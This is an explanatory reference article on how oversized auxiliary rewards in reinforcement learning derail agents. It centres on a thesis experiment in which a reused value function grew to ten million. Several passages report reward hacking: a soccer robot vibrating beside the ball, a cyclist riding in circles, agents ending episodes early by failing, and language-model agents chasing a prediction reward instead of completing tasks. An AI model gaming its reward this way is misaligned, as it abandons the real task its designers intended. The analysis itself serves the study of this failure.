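# How an over-large auxiliary reward stops a reinforcement-learning agent from learning its task

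## Rewards, value estimates and added rewards

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. When a task gives its reward only rarely, designers often add a second reward as a hint. If this added reward is much larger than the task reward, the agent may never obtain the task reward. Schraner (2022), in *Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning*, reported a grid world in which the added reward had grown to about ten million, while the task reward was at most 1, and the agent could no longer learn the task.

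### States, actions and returns

An agent interacts with its environment in steps. At each step it observes the current state (for a robot in a maze, its position), chooses an action, and receives the next state and a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, which may specify one action for each state or give each action a probability. Many tasks are divided into episodes. Each episode begins in a starting state and ends when the agent reaches a terminal state, after which it receives no more reward.

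The agent tries to maximise the return, the discounted sum of all rewards from the present step on:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies each reward once per step of delay. It keeps the sum of rewards finite when the steps never end, and it makes early rewards worth more than late ones, though the difference can be slight. The textbook-length overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calculates that, with gamma at 0.99, a goal worth 1 is worth 0.86 from 15 steps away and 0.84 from 17. A two-step detour therefore lowers that value by about 0.02, so an added reward of a few hundredths along the longer route can make it the better one.

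The value function V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s if it follows a given policy. The action-value Q(s, a) is the expected return if it first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better the action is than what the policy does in that state on average. The advantages in any state average to zero when each action is weighted by its probability under the policy.

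### A corridor worked by hand

An example from the same overview, turned on its side, is a corridor of three cells, A, B and C. The agent can step left or right. The goal is to the right of C, and entering it gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Entering the dead end to the left of A also ends the episode, but with a reward of zero. All other steps give zero reward, and gamma is 0.9.

We can calculate the values by working backwards from the goal. From C, a step to the right earns 1 immediately, so under the best policy V(C) = 1. B is one step further from the reward, so V(B) = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. A is one step further still, so V(A) = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A wrong step in C only delays the reward, because it leads to B, where the agent can turn round. Q(C, left) is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the advantage is 0.81 − 1 = −0.19. A wrong step in A ends the episode, so the agent loses the whole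 0.81.

Values depend on the policy as well as on the agent's position. The last two columns below, calculated for this reference, assume an agent that chooses left or right with equal probability at every step.

| Cell | Value, best policy | Action-value of left, best policy | Action-value of right, best policy | Value, coin-toss policy | Advantage of right, coin-toss policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
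| A | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.170 | +0.170 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.729 | 0.90 | 0.378 | +0.225 |
| C | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.670 | +0.330 |

Even for the coin-tossing agent, stepping right has a positive advantage in every cell, and an untrained agent has no other signal to learn from in this task. These advantages are small, none above 0.33, so a designer has to judge any added reward against differences of that size.

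### How an agent learns its estimates

An agent does not know these values at the start and has to estimate them from experience. A standard method, temporal-difference learning, corrects the estimate after each step:

V(s) ← V(s) + η [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the state the agent left, s′ the state it reached, and r the reward it received on the way. The target, r + γV(s′), is the received reward plus the discounted value estimate for the next state. The bracketed term is the temporal-difference error, and the learning rate η (eta) sets how much of that error one update removes.

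*Reinforcement Learning* applies a closely related rule, Q-learning, to the corridor. Q-learning updates action-values and replaces V(s′) in the formula above with the best action-value in the next state. All estimates begin at zero and the learning rate is 1. In the first episode the agent reaches the goal, and only the value of stepping right from C changes, to 1. The value of stepping right from B rises to 0.9 in the second episode, and that of stepping right from A rises to 0.81 in the third, so the value of the prize spreads back one cell per episode.

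Learning from a target that itself contains an estimate is called bootstrapping. It spreads an error in one state's estimate to the states that lead to it. Under suitable conditions, the estimates converge to the correct values if the agent keeps a table with one entry per state, but they may diverge if it uses a neural network. The update also has only one reward term, so any reward a designer adds is combined with the task's own reward in the same estimate.

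A critic is the part of the agent, usually a neural network, that estimates the value function. Actor-critic methods train it alongside the actor, the network that represents the policy. Both can learn from the temporal-difference error. If the critic's estimates are right, r + γV(s′) equals Q(s, a) on average, so the error equals the advantage on average. A positive error means the action turned out better than the critic predicted.

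Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) works this way. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, counts it among the most widely used algorithms for controlling robots and virtual characters. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), the OpenAI paper that introduced PPO, describes a loop. The agent runs its current policy for a fixed number of steps. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each action by summing the temporal-difference errors from that step on, with shrinking weights. It makes several passes over the same data, raising the probability of actions with a positive advantage, lowering the probability of those with a negative advantage, and fitting the critic to its targets by squared error. A clip removes the incentive to move an action's probability outside a band around its old value, for instance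 0.8 to 1.2 times that value.

Schulman and colleagues tested PPO on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with that clipping range and −0.39 with no clipping or other penalty. But the clip limits only how much the policy changes. In this original form of PPO, an enormous reward still enters the advantages and the critic's targets at full size.

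### How large a value can be

If no reward exceeds R_max, no value can exceed R_max / (1 − γ). *Accelerated Policy Gradient* (2023) proves this for rewards between 0 and R_max. The return is largest when every step gives a reward of R_max, which makes it R_max (1 + γ + γ² + …) = R_max / (1 − γ). The same bound holds for action-values and for the magnitude of advantages. *A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the bound on values for rewards of either sign, with R_max as the largest absolute reward.

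The ceiling is 10 times the largest reward at a gamma of 0.9, 100 times at 0.99, and 1,000 times at 0.999. Values in the corridor stay far below their ceiling of 10 because the agent receives the goal reward only once, when the episode ends. A reward that arrives at every step can come much closer to its ceiling, and many added rewards do arrive at every step. By this reference's own calculation, which assumes the rewards never stop, 0.1 per step at a gamma of 0.9 has a value of 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1, the same as stepping straight into the goal. At a gamma of 0.99, 0.01 per step is enough to reach that value.

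The bound applies to true values, and a critic's estimates can exceed it while they are inaccurate. It also holds only if R_max is fixed. If an added reward grows during training, the bound rises with it.

### Why designers add rewards

The task reward is the reward that the environment itself gives for doing the task. It is often sparse, meaning it is zero for almost all states and actions. This quickly becomes a problem as the corridor gets longer. A coin-tossing agent that starts in A reaches the goal in one episode out of four, but if the corridor has 99 cells and the agent again starts next to the dead end, it succeeds in one episode out of a hundred (both figures were calculated for this reference). Until the first success, every reward is zero, every estimate stays at zero, and the algorithm has nothing to learn from. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement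 Learning* (2026) mentions other faults in task rewards, which can be delayed, coarse, or only an imperfect proxy for what the designer wants.

The common solution is an auxiliary reward, which is any reward added to the task reward to help learning. An auxiliary reward meant to guide the agent towards the task's goal is called a shaping reward. The simplest are written by hand, such as a reward for getting closer to the goal. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) cites successes with handmade rewards in robotics. It also cites a large body of work that learns the reward from videos of human demonstrations or from robot data, or takes it from vision-language models, which are networks trained on images and text. MineCLIP, a learned reward model for agents in the video game Minecraft, compares the last few frames of play with a goal described in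 words, such as shearing a sheep for wool, and gives a larger reward the better they match.

An exploration bonus, also called intrinsic reward, rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states, since one of them may hold the task reward. It needs no knowledge of the goal. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues review the main designs in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024). Some designs count how often the agent has visited each state and give more reward for the rarer ones, or estimate these counts when there are too many states to list. Others train a second network to predict what will happen next and reward the agent in proportion to the prediction error.

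The remaining source is a value function from an earlier task. This is a reasonable choice because a value function already indicates how promising each state is, which is what a good hint should convey. Forbes and colleagues recount that Ng, Harada and Russell proposed in 1999 to base a shaping reward on the best policy's value function, and that agents in a grid world learned faster with it. They used potential-based shaping, in which the added reward is only the discounted change in a number assigned to each state. Under stated conditions, this method leaves the best policies unchanged, which other shaping rewards don't guarantee.

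Whatever its source, the auxiliary reward f usually enters training through a weighted sum:

total reward = r + w × f

where r is the task reward and w the weight. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that designers typically tune the weight by hand and then keep it fixed, although it can strongly affect learning and the right balance may vary between tasks, stages of training and even states. *World Model Agents with Change-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2025) describes the dilemma for an exploration bonus: with too high a weight the agent neglects its task, and with too low a weight it may explore too little. A search over candidate weights, for two learning algorithms in two game-like environments, found the best results between 0.001 and 0.005. The search used a single training run for each setting, so the exact figures deserve little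 trust.

A small weight is no protection by itself, because w has meaning only together with the size of f. For any fixed policy, the value of the total reward is the value of the task reward plus w times the value of the auxiliary reward. Take a weight of 0.0025, a gamma of 0.99 and an auxiliary reward of 1 at every step without end. The auxiliary part then adds 0.0025 × 100 = 0.25 to each value, which a goal worth 1 can survive. If the auxiliary reward is 1,000 per step, the same weight adds 250. (This too is a calculation made for this reference.)

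### Three ways for it to go wrong

An auxiliary reward can slow the agent's learning of the task, lead it to pursue the auxiliary reward instead, or prevent it from learning any useful behaviour. Early in training, these three outcomes can look the same because each can produce a task score near zero.

If an added reward only slows learning, the agent still solves the task, but needs more training steps than it would have without that reward. A bonus based on visit counts can plausibly have this effect. At first it encourages the agent to explore every side passage, but it shrinks as the counts rise, and the best behaviour then depends on the task reward again.

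More training does not help an agent that has learned to collect the auxiliary reward instead of doing its task. Forbes and colleagues cite a soccer robot that was rewarded for touching the ball and learned to stand beside it and vibrate. They also cite a simulated cyclist that was rewarded for moving towards a goal and learned to ride in small circles without ever reaching it. Both agents learned to earn the reward they were given. Such behaviour can maximise the total reward, and further training will then only refine it.

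The third possibility is that the agent learns neither to solve the task nor to gather the auxiliary reward. In this case the total reward may still favour solving the task, but the learning fails to pick out the better actions. Schraner explains the grid-world failure in roughly this way, saying that the hint was so large that it overshadowed the task reward. A task score of zero does not confirm this explanation, because an agent that prolonged its episodes to collect the hint more often would also score zero.

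## A value function reused as reward that grew to ten million

The added reward of ten million arose in an experiment on curriculum learning, which trains an agent on a sequence of tasks so that each one prepares it for the next. Schraner ran the experiment for a master's thesis at the University of Applied Sciences Northwestern Switzerland. One method in the comparison rewarded the agent at every step with the value that its critic had learned for the current state on the previous task. This reward grew without anyone setting it high, probably because each new critic learned to predict a reward that the previous critic had supplied.

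### A teacher, a student and 18 mazes

The design has two agents. A teacher chooses a task, a student trains on it for a while, and the teacher receives the student's scores and chooses again. *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (Matiisen et al., 2017) had described this arrangement, with a student that learned to add decimal numbers and navigate in Minecraft. Schraner made the teacher a reinforcement-learning agent as well and trained both with PPO at the same time.

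The tasks were 18 mazes from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. The easiest are empty rooms with a goal square. In harder ones the student has to find a key, unlock a door or pass through a series of rooms. The student receives nothing until it succeeds, and then a single reward of

r = 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / steps allowed)

In a maze that allows 640 steps, a route of 18 steps earns 0.97 and a route of 28 steps earns 0.96.

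The student's network had roughly 400,000 weights. Its policy and value estimate were two outputs on top of shared layers, and the value output had no activation function, so nothing in the network capped the size of the estimate. Training lasted 1,000 teacher steps of 10,000 student steps each, or 10 million student steps. After every teacher step, the student played 100 episodes of each maze. The total mean return is the sum of the student's 18 average scores.

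Schraner compared three ways of carrying knowledge from one task to the next:

- Weight transfer copied the whole network, policy and critic together. A freshly initialised output could have sent damaging updates through the shared layers, so both outputs moved with them.
- Reward transfer kept the old critic as a source of reward. On each new task the student received r + V_old(s), where V_old is the value function from the task before. The first task had no such addition.
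- Combined transfer did both.

The argument for reusing values was that all the mazes obey the same rules, so a state with a high value in one should have a high value in another. The old value went into the reward at full weight. The thesis builds on work by Narvekar and Stone, who had transferred values in potential-based form, which a later section covers.

### Scores and value maps

The table gives the total mean return at the end of training for seven versions of the learned teacher and four baselines that followed fixed rules. The seven versions differed in what they observed about the student. Each entry is the best of three random seeds.

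| How the tasks were chosen | Weight transfer | Reward transfer | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher sees history of scores | 2.34 | 1.38 | 0 |
| Teacher sees score on last task | 4.44 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Teacher sees change in scores | 4.17 | 1.01 | 0 |
| Teacher sees size of change | 3.35 | 1.11 | 0.32 |
| Teacher sees moving average | 4.35 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Teacher sees fast minus slow average | 3.72 | 1.22 | 0 |
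| Teacher sees compressed student weights | 1.64 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Rule: uniform random choice | 1.75 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| Rule: largest improvement | 2.71 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Rule: highest score ("Thompson sampling") | 1.94 | 2.83 | 0 |
| Rule: steepest learning curve ("window") | 2.28 | 0.45 | 0.52 |

Weight transfer did best in ten of the eleven rows. Reward transfer mostly ended between about 0.5 and 1.4. The exception was 2.83 under Thompson sampling, with a standard deviation of 1.1 across three seeds. That spread implies that the worst run scored about 1 or less (a calculation made for this reference), so the result shows that reward transfer can work but gives little evidence of how often it does.

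Each entry is the best of three seeds, so the seven combinations that scored zero account for 21 runs without a single success in the final evaluation. The other four combinations scored at most 0.52. They solved 17% of the mazes, where any average above zero counted as solved.

In the learning curves for combined transfer, the students' return fell from about 0.7 to 0 within the first ten teacher steps and never recovered. An agent that moves at random will sometimes reach the goal in a small empty room, so a student that had merely failed to learn should have kept some of its early score. Training made the policy worse. The student may have learned to avoid the goal so that it could keep collecting the added reward, or very large updates may have damaged the policy. The next two sections examine these possibilities.

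Schraner then plotted the added reward for every square of two empty rooms. After reward transfer alone, the old critic's values lay between 0.12 and 0.16 and varied across the room with no visible relation to the goal. After combined transfer, they were about 10 million and almost identical everywhere. At that size, the 32-bit floating-point numbers standard in machine learning are spaced 1 apart, which is as large as the entire task reward.

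### From one value function to the next

A value is already a sum of future rewards. Reward transfer pays out that sum at every step, and the next critic adds up the payments. An idealised calculation, made for this reference, shows how quickly this can grow. Assume that the old critic gives every state the same value c, that episodes never end, and that the new critic fits its targets completely. If the task pays r per step, the student receives r + c per step, and the next value is

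c_new = (r + c) / (1 − γ)

The thesis used a gamma of 0.999, so each task multiplies c by 1,000. A value of 0.14, the middle of the range seen under reward transfer alone, becomes 140 after one task, 140,000 after two and 140 million after three, so the task reward soon makes no difference to the sum.

PPO moves more slowly than this because it does not train the critic to convergence. In the usual implementation, the critic's target is the lambda-return, which is the current estimate plus PPO's weighted sum of temporal-difference errors. Each error's weight is γλ times the weight of the one before. Lambda (λ), set between 0 and 1, determines how far ahead the sum reaches, and it was 0.95 in the thesis.

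Under combined transfer the student starts the new task with the old critic's weights, so its own estimate is also c. Leaving out the task reward, every temporal-difference error is then

c + γc − c = γc

The first c is the added reward, γc is the discounted estimate for the next state, and the last c is the estimate for the current state. The weighted sum of these errors is γc / (1 − γλ), or 19.6c, and adding the current estimate gives a target of 20.6c. If we again assume that episodes never end, and the critic fits that target once per task, its values grow as follows.

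| Tasks with added reward | Complete fitting | One fit to the lambda-return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 140 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 140,000 | 59 |
| 3 | 140 million | 1,225 |
| 4 | 140 billion | 25,000 |
| 5 | 140 trillion | 520,000 |
| 6 | 140 quadrillion | 10.7 million |

The last figure in the right-hand column is close to the values in the value maps. The match is only weak evidence, because the thesis does not state how many tasks came before the maps were made. Still, the table shows that a handful of tasks could be enough to produce values of this size.

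The same arithmetic can explain why the values were nearly equal. Take two squares with old values of 0.12 and 0.16, and an agent that crosses from one to the other with a probability of 5% per step. Wherever it starts, it will spend about half of a long future in each square, so the sums it collects are almost the same. With complete fitting, the average value rises from 0.14 to 140 in one task while the gap between the squares rises only from 0.04 to 0.4. After a second task the average is 140,000 and the gap about 4. The absolute gap has grown a hundredfold, but relative to the values it has almost vanished. (This example, too, was calculated for this reference.)

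### Episodes that end, critics that lag

Growth is slower in real episodes because they end. The thesis limits them to 100 steps in the smallest room and 1,080 in the hardest maze. With these limits, complete fitting multiplies c by an average of about 49 over an episode in the smallest room and 389 in the hardest maze, instead of 1,000. These figures assume that the student never reaches the goal, and that the critic has no information about the time left and assigns no value to anything after the limit. The lambda-return is less affected because its weights fade over roughly 20 steps, and most of an episode is more than 20 steps from the end.

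A student that walks straight to the goal would produce an extremely uneven value map. If it starts 18 steps away, the value at its starting square grows by a factor of 18 on the first task and passes 10 million on the thirteenth, not counting the task reward. From the square next to the goal, the student collects the added reward only once before the episode ends, so the value there stays at 0.14. The flat maps in the thesis therefore fit a student that wandered without finishing, or a critic that had learned one huge number for all inputs, but not a student that was still solving the rooms.

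The assumption of a good fit is the weakest part of the calculation. According to the hyperparameter table in the thesis, 40 copies of the environment ran for 256 steps each between updates, for a total of 10,240 steps, about as many as the student took on a whole task. Training then made two passes over the data as a single batch, so the critic received about two gradient updates per task, far too few for a complete fit. One chapter gives 100,000 student steps per task, where the others give 10,000. With 100,000 steps, there would be about ten batches per task, and ten complete fits in a row would multiply c by 181.

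The value still grows when the critic fits its target poorly, as long as the critic's weights carry over from one task to the next. If each task closes a fraction f of the gap between the critic's estimate and its target, it multiplies the value by 1 + 19.6f, which is above 1 for any positive f. At an f of 1%, the value grows from 0.14 to 10 million in about 100 tasks. At 0.1%, it takes about 930, just within the experiment's 1,000 teacher steps.

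f would probably shrink as the values rose, because the thesis used gradient clipping and the Adam optimiser, which changes each weight by roughly the learning rate per update, however large the error. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and some 20 updates in the first ten teacher steps, a typical weight could have moved by only about 0.006. The critic's output seems unlikely to have reached ten million so early, yet the return had already fallen to zero by then. If the listed settings are right, the student may have failed while the added reward was still far below ten million. A plot of the critic's average value after each task would confirm or refute this inference.

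### Why fresh weights may break the loop

Reward transfer alone uses the same formula for the added reward, yet its values stayed near 0.14, probably because the critic started from different weights. The thesis describes copying the weights as a separate method, which suggests that reward transfer alone began each task with a newly initialised network, but it does not state this outright.

If the critic did start afresh, its first estimates were close to zero. With an added reward of c, the lambda-return is then c / (1 − γλ), or 19.6c. A critic that moves a fraction f of the way from zero to this return ends at 19.6f × c, which is larger than c only if f exceeds about 5%. Below that, each new critic's estimates are smaller than the last one's, and the added reward shrinks until it consists mostly of random initial outputs. A critic with inherited weights has no such minimum, because it starts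 from the previous estimates and adds to them.

This explanation is an inference, and the evidence for it is mixed. Under reward transfer the total mean return stayed around 1 throughout training, as expected if the student repeatedly started again and had only two updates to learn each task. The scattered values also look like the output of a barely trained network. But the best run under Thompson sampling averaged 0.92 in the largest empty room, which is hard to achieve in two updates from scratch. Fresh weights also would not prevent the growth if the critic trained to completion on every task. The factor would again be 1,000, because a complete fit does not depend on the starting point.

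### The weight at which growth begins

Many designers would multiply the reused value by a small weight η, so that the student receives r + ηV_old(s). (The letter is the usual one for this weight and has nothing to do with the learning rate of the previous section.) For a uniform value c and no task reward, the temporal-difference error of a critic with inherited weights becomes

ηc + γc − c = (η + γ − 1)c

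When η is greater than 1 − γ, the error is positive and the estimate rises. When η is smaller, the estimate falls. The threshold therefore does not depend on lambda or on how well the critic fits its targets. Complete fitting multiplies c by η / (1 − γ), and refreshing the reused value after every update makes each update multiply c by γ + η. Both factors exceed 1 exactly when η is greater than 1 − γ.

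At the thesis's gamma of 0.999, the weight has to stay below 0.001. Schraner used a weight of 1, a thousand times that limit. The limit rises to 0.01 at a gamma of 0.99 and to 0.1 at 0.9, so this kind of reuse is more fragile when the planning horizon is long.

Below the threshold, the values settle, though not at their original level. A task that gives a reward of r at every step has a value of r / (1 − γ) on its own, and this converges to r / (1 − γ − η) when the reused value is added to the reward. With γ = 0.999 and η = 0.0005, that is 2,000r instead of 1,000r. Exactly at the threshold, if the value function is fitted completely on each task, the value grows by r / (1 − γ) per task and never settles.

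The threshold is exact only for episodes that never end. The weight can be larger when episodes finish early, because the added reward has less time to accumulate. But a weight below 1 − γ is sufficient in every case. For a fixed policy and complete fitting, each round multiplies the distance to the final values by at most η / (1 − γ), whether or not the values are uniform.

### Other explanations for the growth

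Schraner qualified the explanation that the value estimate increases itself with "We believe". The thesis contains no plot of the values over time and no run that carries over only the critic's weights or only the policy's. Such a run could show which part of the combination matters.

Value estimates can grow without limit even when all rewards are zero. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) works through a classic case that Baird published in 1995. Five states lead to a sixth, the sixth leads back to itself, and one shared weight helps to determine all six estimates. If the sixth state's estimate is high enough, updates at the other five states each raise the shared weight to bring their estimates closer to it, and only the update at the sixth lowers the weight. The net increase raises the sixth estimate, and the process repeats. The approximation can represent the correct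 answer, which is zero everywhere, but learning moves away from it.

Such divergence requires a combination of function approximation, bootstrapping, and training on data whose distribution does not match the policy being evaluated. PPO has the first two but little of the third, since it discards its data after a few passes. The thesis's weight-transfer runs also count against this explanation, because they used the same network and algorithm without the added reward, and their scores rose throughout training. The added reward therefore seems necessary for the failure.

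The collapse in scores may not be due to the reused value alone, because the training set-up could also fail without it. When Schraner trained students directly on the largest empty room, with no curriculum and no added reward, performance broke down after about 4 million steps and did not recover. This happened with all three seeds, and the thesis suggests poorly chosen hyperparameters as the probable cause. In the combined runs, by contrast, scores collapsed faster and under almost every way of choosing tasks, and the value maps reached ten million.

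The thesis tested no remedy, but it suggests using the average of the last few value functions as the added reward in future work. By this reference's calculation, this would slow the growth without stopping it. If each value function is fitted completely and gamma is 0.999, averaging the last five lowers the growth factor per task from 1,000 to about 200.

### Similar loops since 2022

No one appears to have published a replication of the combined runs. The most similar method, from *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025), improves learning. It also turns an agent's own value estimate into an added reward and updates it throughout training, but it uses the estimate as a potential, so the agent receives η times the discounted change in value, γV(s′) − V(s), instead of the value itself.

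For a uniform value c, this added reward is −η(1 − γ)c, a small deduction that grows with c and so counteracts inflation. If a critic fits completely to a reward that contains the old value as a potential with weight 1, the old value is subtracted once from the new one, whereas using the raw value as reward with a gamma of 0.999 would add it a thousand times.

Adamczyk and colleagues proved that their method converges for any η between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), if the agent keeps its values in a table. The values converge to the ordinary ones divided by 1 + η. At γ = 0.999 the upper limit is about 0.0005, half the threshold for the raw value, but potentials can still work above the limit that the proof guarantees. In a 7-by-7 grid world, learning kept getting faster as η rose to roughly three times that limit, where it needed about 20% fewer steps than without the added reward.

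When a neural network was trained on 40 Atari games, the best weight was about 2, roughly 400 times the proven limit for the gamma of 0.99 used there. Self-shaping raised the typical score from 45% to 60% of the human level. It improved the score by more than 10% in 21 games and did harm in six, and overall performance fell at weights above 2. By the formula above, using the raw value as the reward with a weight of 2 would have multiplied a uniform estimate by 2.99 at every complete update. An agent can evidently learn from its own value estimates without an explosion if the form of the reward keeps them from accumulating.

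It is not known how far this stability extends. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a review from August 2026, notes that more families of methods draw their added reward from the agent's own estimates than from any other source. It found no general result on when such feedback is stable, and it warns that proofs for tabular methods do not automatically carry over to neural networks. It suggests two safeguards: computing the potential from a target network, which is a copy of the critic that changes more slowly, and updating the potential less often than the critic. The Atari experiments give a reason to doubt the first suggestion, because Adamczyk and colleagues expected a target network to help but found that the rapidly changing critic worked much better.

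Language-model agents have since also influenced their own reward, though through a different mechanism. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, rewarded such agents for correctly predicting their next observation. This reward could total at most 0.1 per episode, compared with 10 for completing a household task in a text-based simulator. The agents still ended up making nearly perfect predictions and completing almost no tasks. The training algorithm divides rewards by their spread within a group of attempts, which enlarges even a tiny added reward when all attempts fail. It estimates advantages from the group rather than from a critic, so there was no value function to inflate.

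*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) studies models rewarded for agreeing with the majority of their own sampled answers. This reward has a fixed range, but the model can settle on one answer, correct or not. In the paper's experiments with free-form answers, adding an exploration bonus before the normalising division prevented this collapse.

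## When the added reward makes avoiding the task the best behaviour

Schraner's students may have stayed away from the goal because doing so earned them more reward. An added reward can make avoiding the task the best policy, and then even an agent that learns perfectly will not do the task. Whether this happens depends on the size of the added reward and on what ends an episode.

### A bonus for every step

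Suppose the agent receives a constant bonus b at every step, on top of the task reward. If the task never ends, every policy collects the same extra b / (1 − γ), so the best policy doesn't change, however large b is. Nor does it change if all episodes have the same length. In a maze, however, reaching the goal usually ends the episode, so an agent that finishes early gives up the bonuses for the remaining steps.

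Let the goal be worth R and lie n steps away, and let the episode stop after H steps in any case. An agent that walks straight to the goal has a return of

b(1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹) + γⁿ⁻¹R

and one that stays away until time runs out has a return of

b(1 + γ + … + γᴴ⁻¹)

The first n bonuses appear in both sums. Staying away is therefore better if the later bonuses are worth more than the goal:

b(γⁿ + … + γᴴ⁻¹) > γⁿ⁻¹R

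Summing the series and solving for b gives the threshold:

b > R(1 − γ) / (γ(1 − γᴴ⁻ⁿ))

With a discount factor of 0.999, a limit of 100 steps and a goal worth 1 that is six steps away, the threshold is about 0.011. This is close to 1/94, the goal reward divided by the number of steps the agent would give up by finishing. The table, calculated for this reference with R = 1, shows how the threshold changes with the discount factor and the time limit.

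| Discount factor | Step limit | Steps to the goal | Bonus above which avoiding the goal pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 6 | 0.111 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 6 | 0.017 |
| 0.999 | 100 | 6 | 0.011 |
| 0.999 | 640 | 18 | 0.0022 |
| 0.999 | none | any | 0.0010 |

An agent that knows how much time is left can do better still by collecting the bonus until the last moment and then stepping into the goal. Each step of delay adds γb in bonus and reduces the value of the task reward by (1 − γ)R, so waiting increases the return when b exceeds R(1 − γ)/γ. At a gamma of 0.999, that threshold is only 0.001. Such an agent succeeds in every episode, so the problem would not show in its success rate. If the task reward falls with time, as in Schraner's mazes, the agent loses more by waiting. In a room with a limit of 100 steps, the task reward falls by 0.009 per step, which raises the threshold for b to about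 0.01.

### Reward transfer was already over the threshold

Under reward transfer alone, the old critic's values lay between 0.12 and 0.16, more than ten times the threshold for a small room. With a constant bonus of 0.14, the smallest room's limit of 100 steps, and a goal six steps away, walking straight to the goal gives a return of 1.8 by this reference's calculation, and wandering until time runs out gives 13.3. An ordinary-looking value estimate, added to the reward at every step, is therefore enough to make avoiding the goal the best policy, even if the estimate isn't inflated.

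Yet students with reward transfer did solve some mazes. If their added reward stayed near 0.14, they succeeded only because they had not learned to maximise the reward they were given, and longer training might have lowered their scores. Alternatively, the added reward may sometimes have been negative. A critic that starts each task with new random weights, as these critics probably did, can settle on values slightly below zero as easily as above it. Each step would then lower the student's total reward, giving it a reason to finish quickly. That would help explain the run under Thompson sampling that averaged 0.92 in the largest empty room. The thesis's value maps cover only two rooms, too few to show which explanation is right.

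The same threshold may help explain why scores under combined transfer fell to zero within ten teacher steps, probably before the critic's output could have reached ten million. If the first critic's values were near 0.14, students had an incentive to avoid the goal from their second task on, but this does not show that they followed it.

### Penalties that make early failure attractive

The added reward can also be negative. Designers often give the agent a small penalty per step so that it finishes quickly, but if an episode can also end in failure, the agent can stop the penalties by failing. In the three-cell corridor from the first section, an agent in cell A can end the episode in one step by entering the dead end, or walk three steps to the goal. With a penalty of c per step and a gamma of 0.9, the dead end gives a return of −c and the goal gives 0.81 − 2.71c. The dead end is better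 when c exceeds 0.47 (a calculation made for this reference). An agent that has never found the goal can compare only the penalties, so any penalty favours the quickest ending.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, describe how the sign of the reward affects an agent's behaviour in Atari games. A reward of +1 for every step alive is enough for a high score in some games, such as Breakout, where longer episodes have higher scores. With negative rewards, the agent tries to end the episode as quickly as possible.

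Standard software sets the value after the end of an episode to zero. If all rewards are negative, ending the episode is therefore better for the agent than continuing, even if it ends in failure. Kobayashi (2023) measured this effect in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State*. One test task was to balance a double pendulum, which normally gives a reward of up to 10 per step. Kobayashi subtracted 10 from every reward and trained 12 agents in each condition. With an algorithm based on PPO, the average score in one simulator was 5,501 with the original rewards and 36 with the shifted ones. With another actor-critic algorithm, it fell from 8,662 to 36.

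The experiment on a real robot had the same flaw without any deliberate shift. Five motorised joints, connected in a chain, hung from a bar and had to swing together as widely as possible. The reward was always negative, and an episode ended in failure if any motor drew more than 1 ampere. With the value after failure set to zero, the robot learned to fail as fast as it could, as expected when failing ends the negative rewards. Each method had only three trials.

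Kobayashi's remedy lowers the learning target whenever an episode ends, but by less if the final situation is steady. It raised the two shifted pendulum scores to 6,020 and 8,132, and only the robot trained this way managed the synchronised swing. Results were mixed on tasks with sparse rewards. The remedy is also wrong for a positive bonus, because it makes every ending less attractive, including reaching the goal. Kobayashi considers it tolerable for an agent to keep searching after a success, but an agent with a bonus above the threshold already has too little reason to finish.

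Another approach lets the return from the bonus continue past the end of the episode. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) did this for an exploration bonus in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*. They trained one value estimate for the bonus, which carries on across games, and another for the task reward, which stops when the game ends. They did this to improve exploration, because an agent that loses all future bonuses when it dies may become too cautious to try a difficult passage. The method also removes the incentive described above. If a constant bonus b continues into the next episode, it adds b / (1 − γ) to the value of every state, so the agent loses no bonus by finishing. The task return still has to stop at the end of the game, since otherwise the agent could collect an early reward, die on purpose and repeat.

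### The bicycle and the soccer robot

An agent can also earn an added reward indefinitely by moving in a loop, even if the reward is not constant. The best-known case is in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), where a simulated cyclist had to learn to balance and to ride to a goal at the same time. In the first experiments, the agent received a reward for riding towards the goal and no penalty for riding away from it. It circled its starting point at a distance of 20 to 50 metres, earning more reward with every lap (quoted in Klassen's 2016 course slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

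Klassen reduces the problem to a short row of states in which each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. To guide the agent, the designer adds 3 to the reward for every step towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back still earns −1, so each pair of steps earns 1. Without discounting, going back and forth a hundred times earns as much as the goal reward, and the agent can earn more by continuing.

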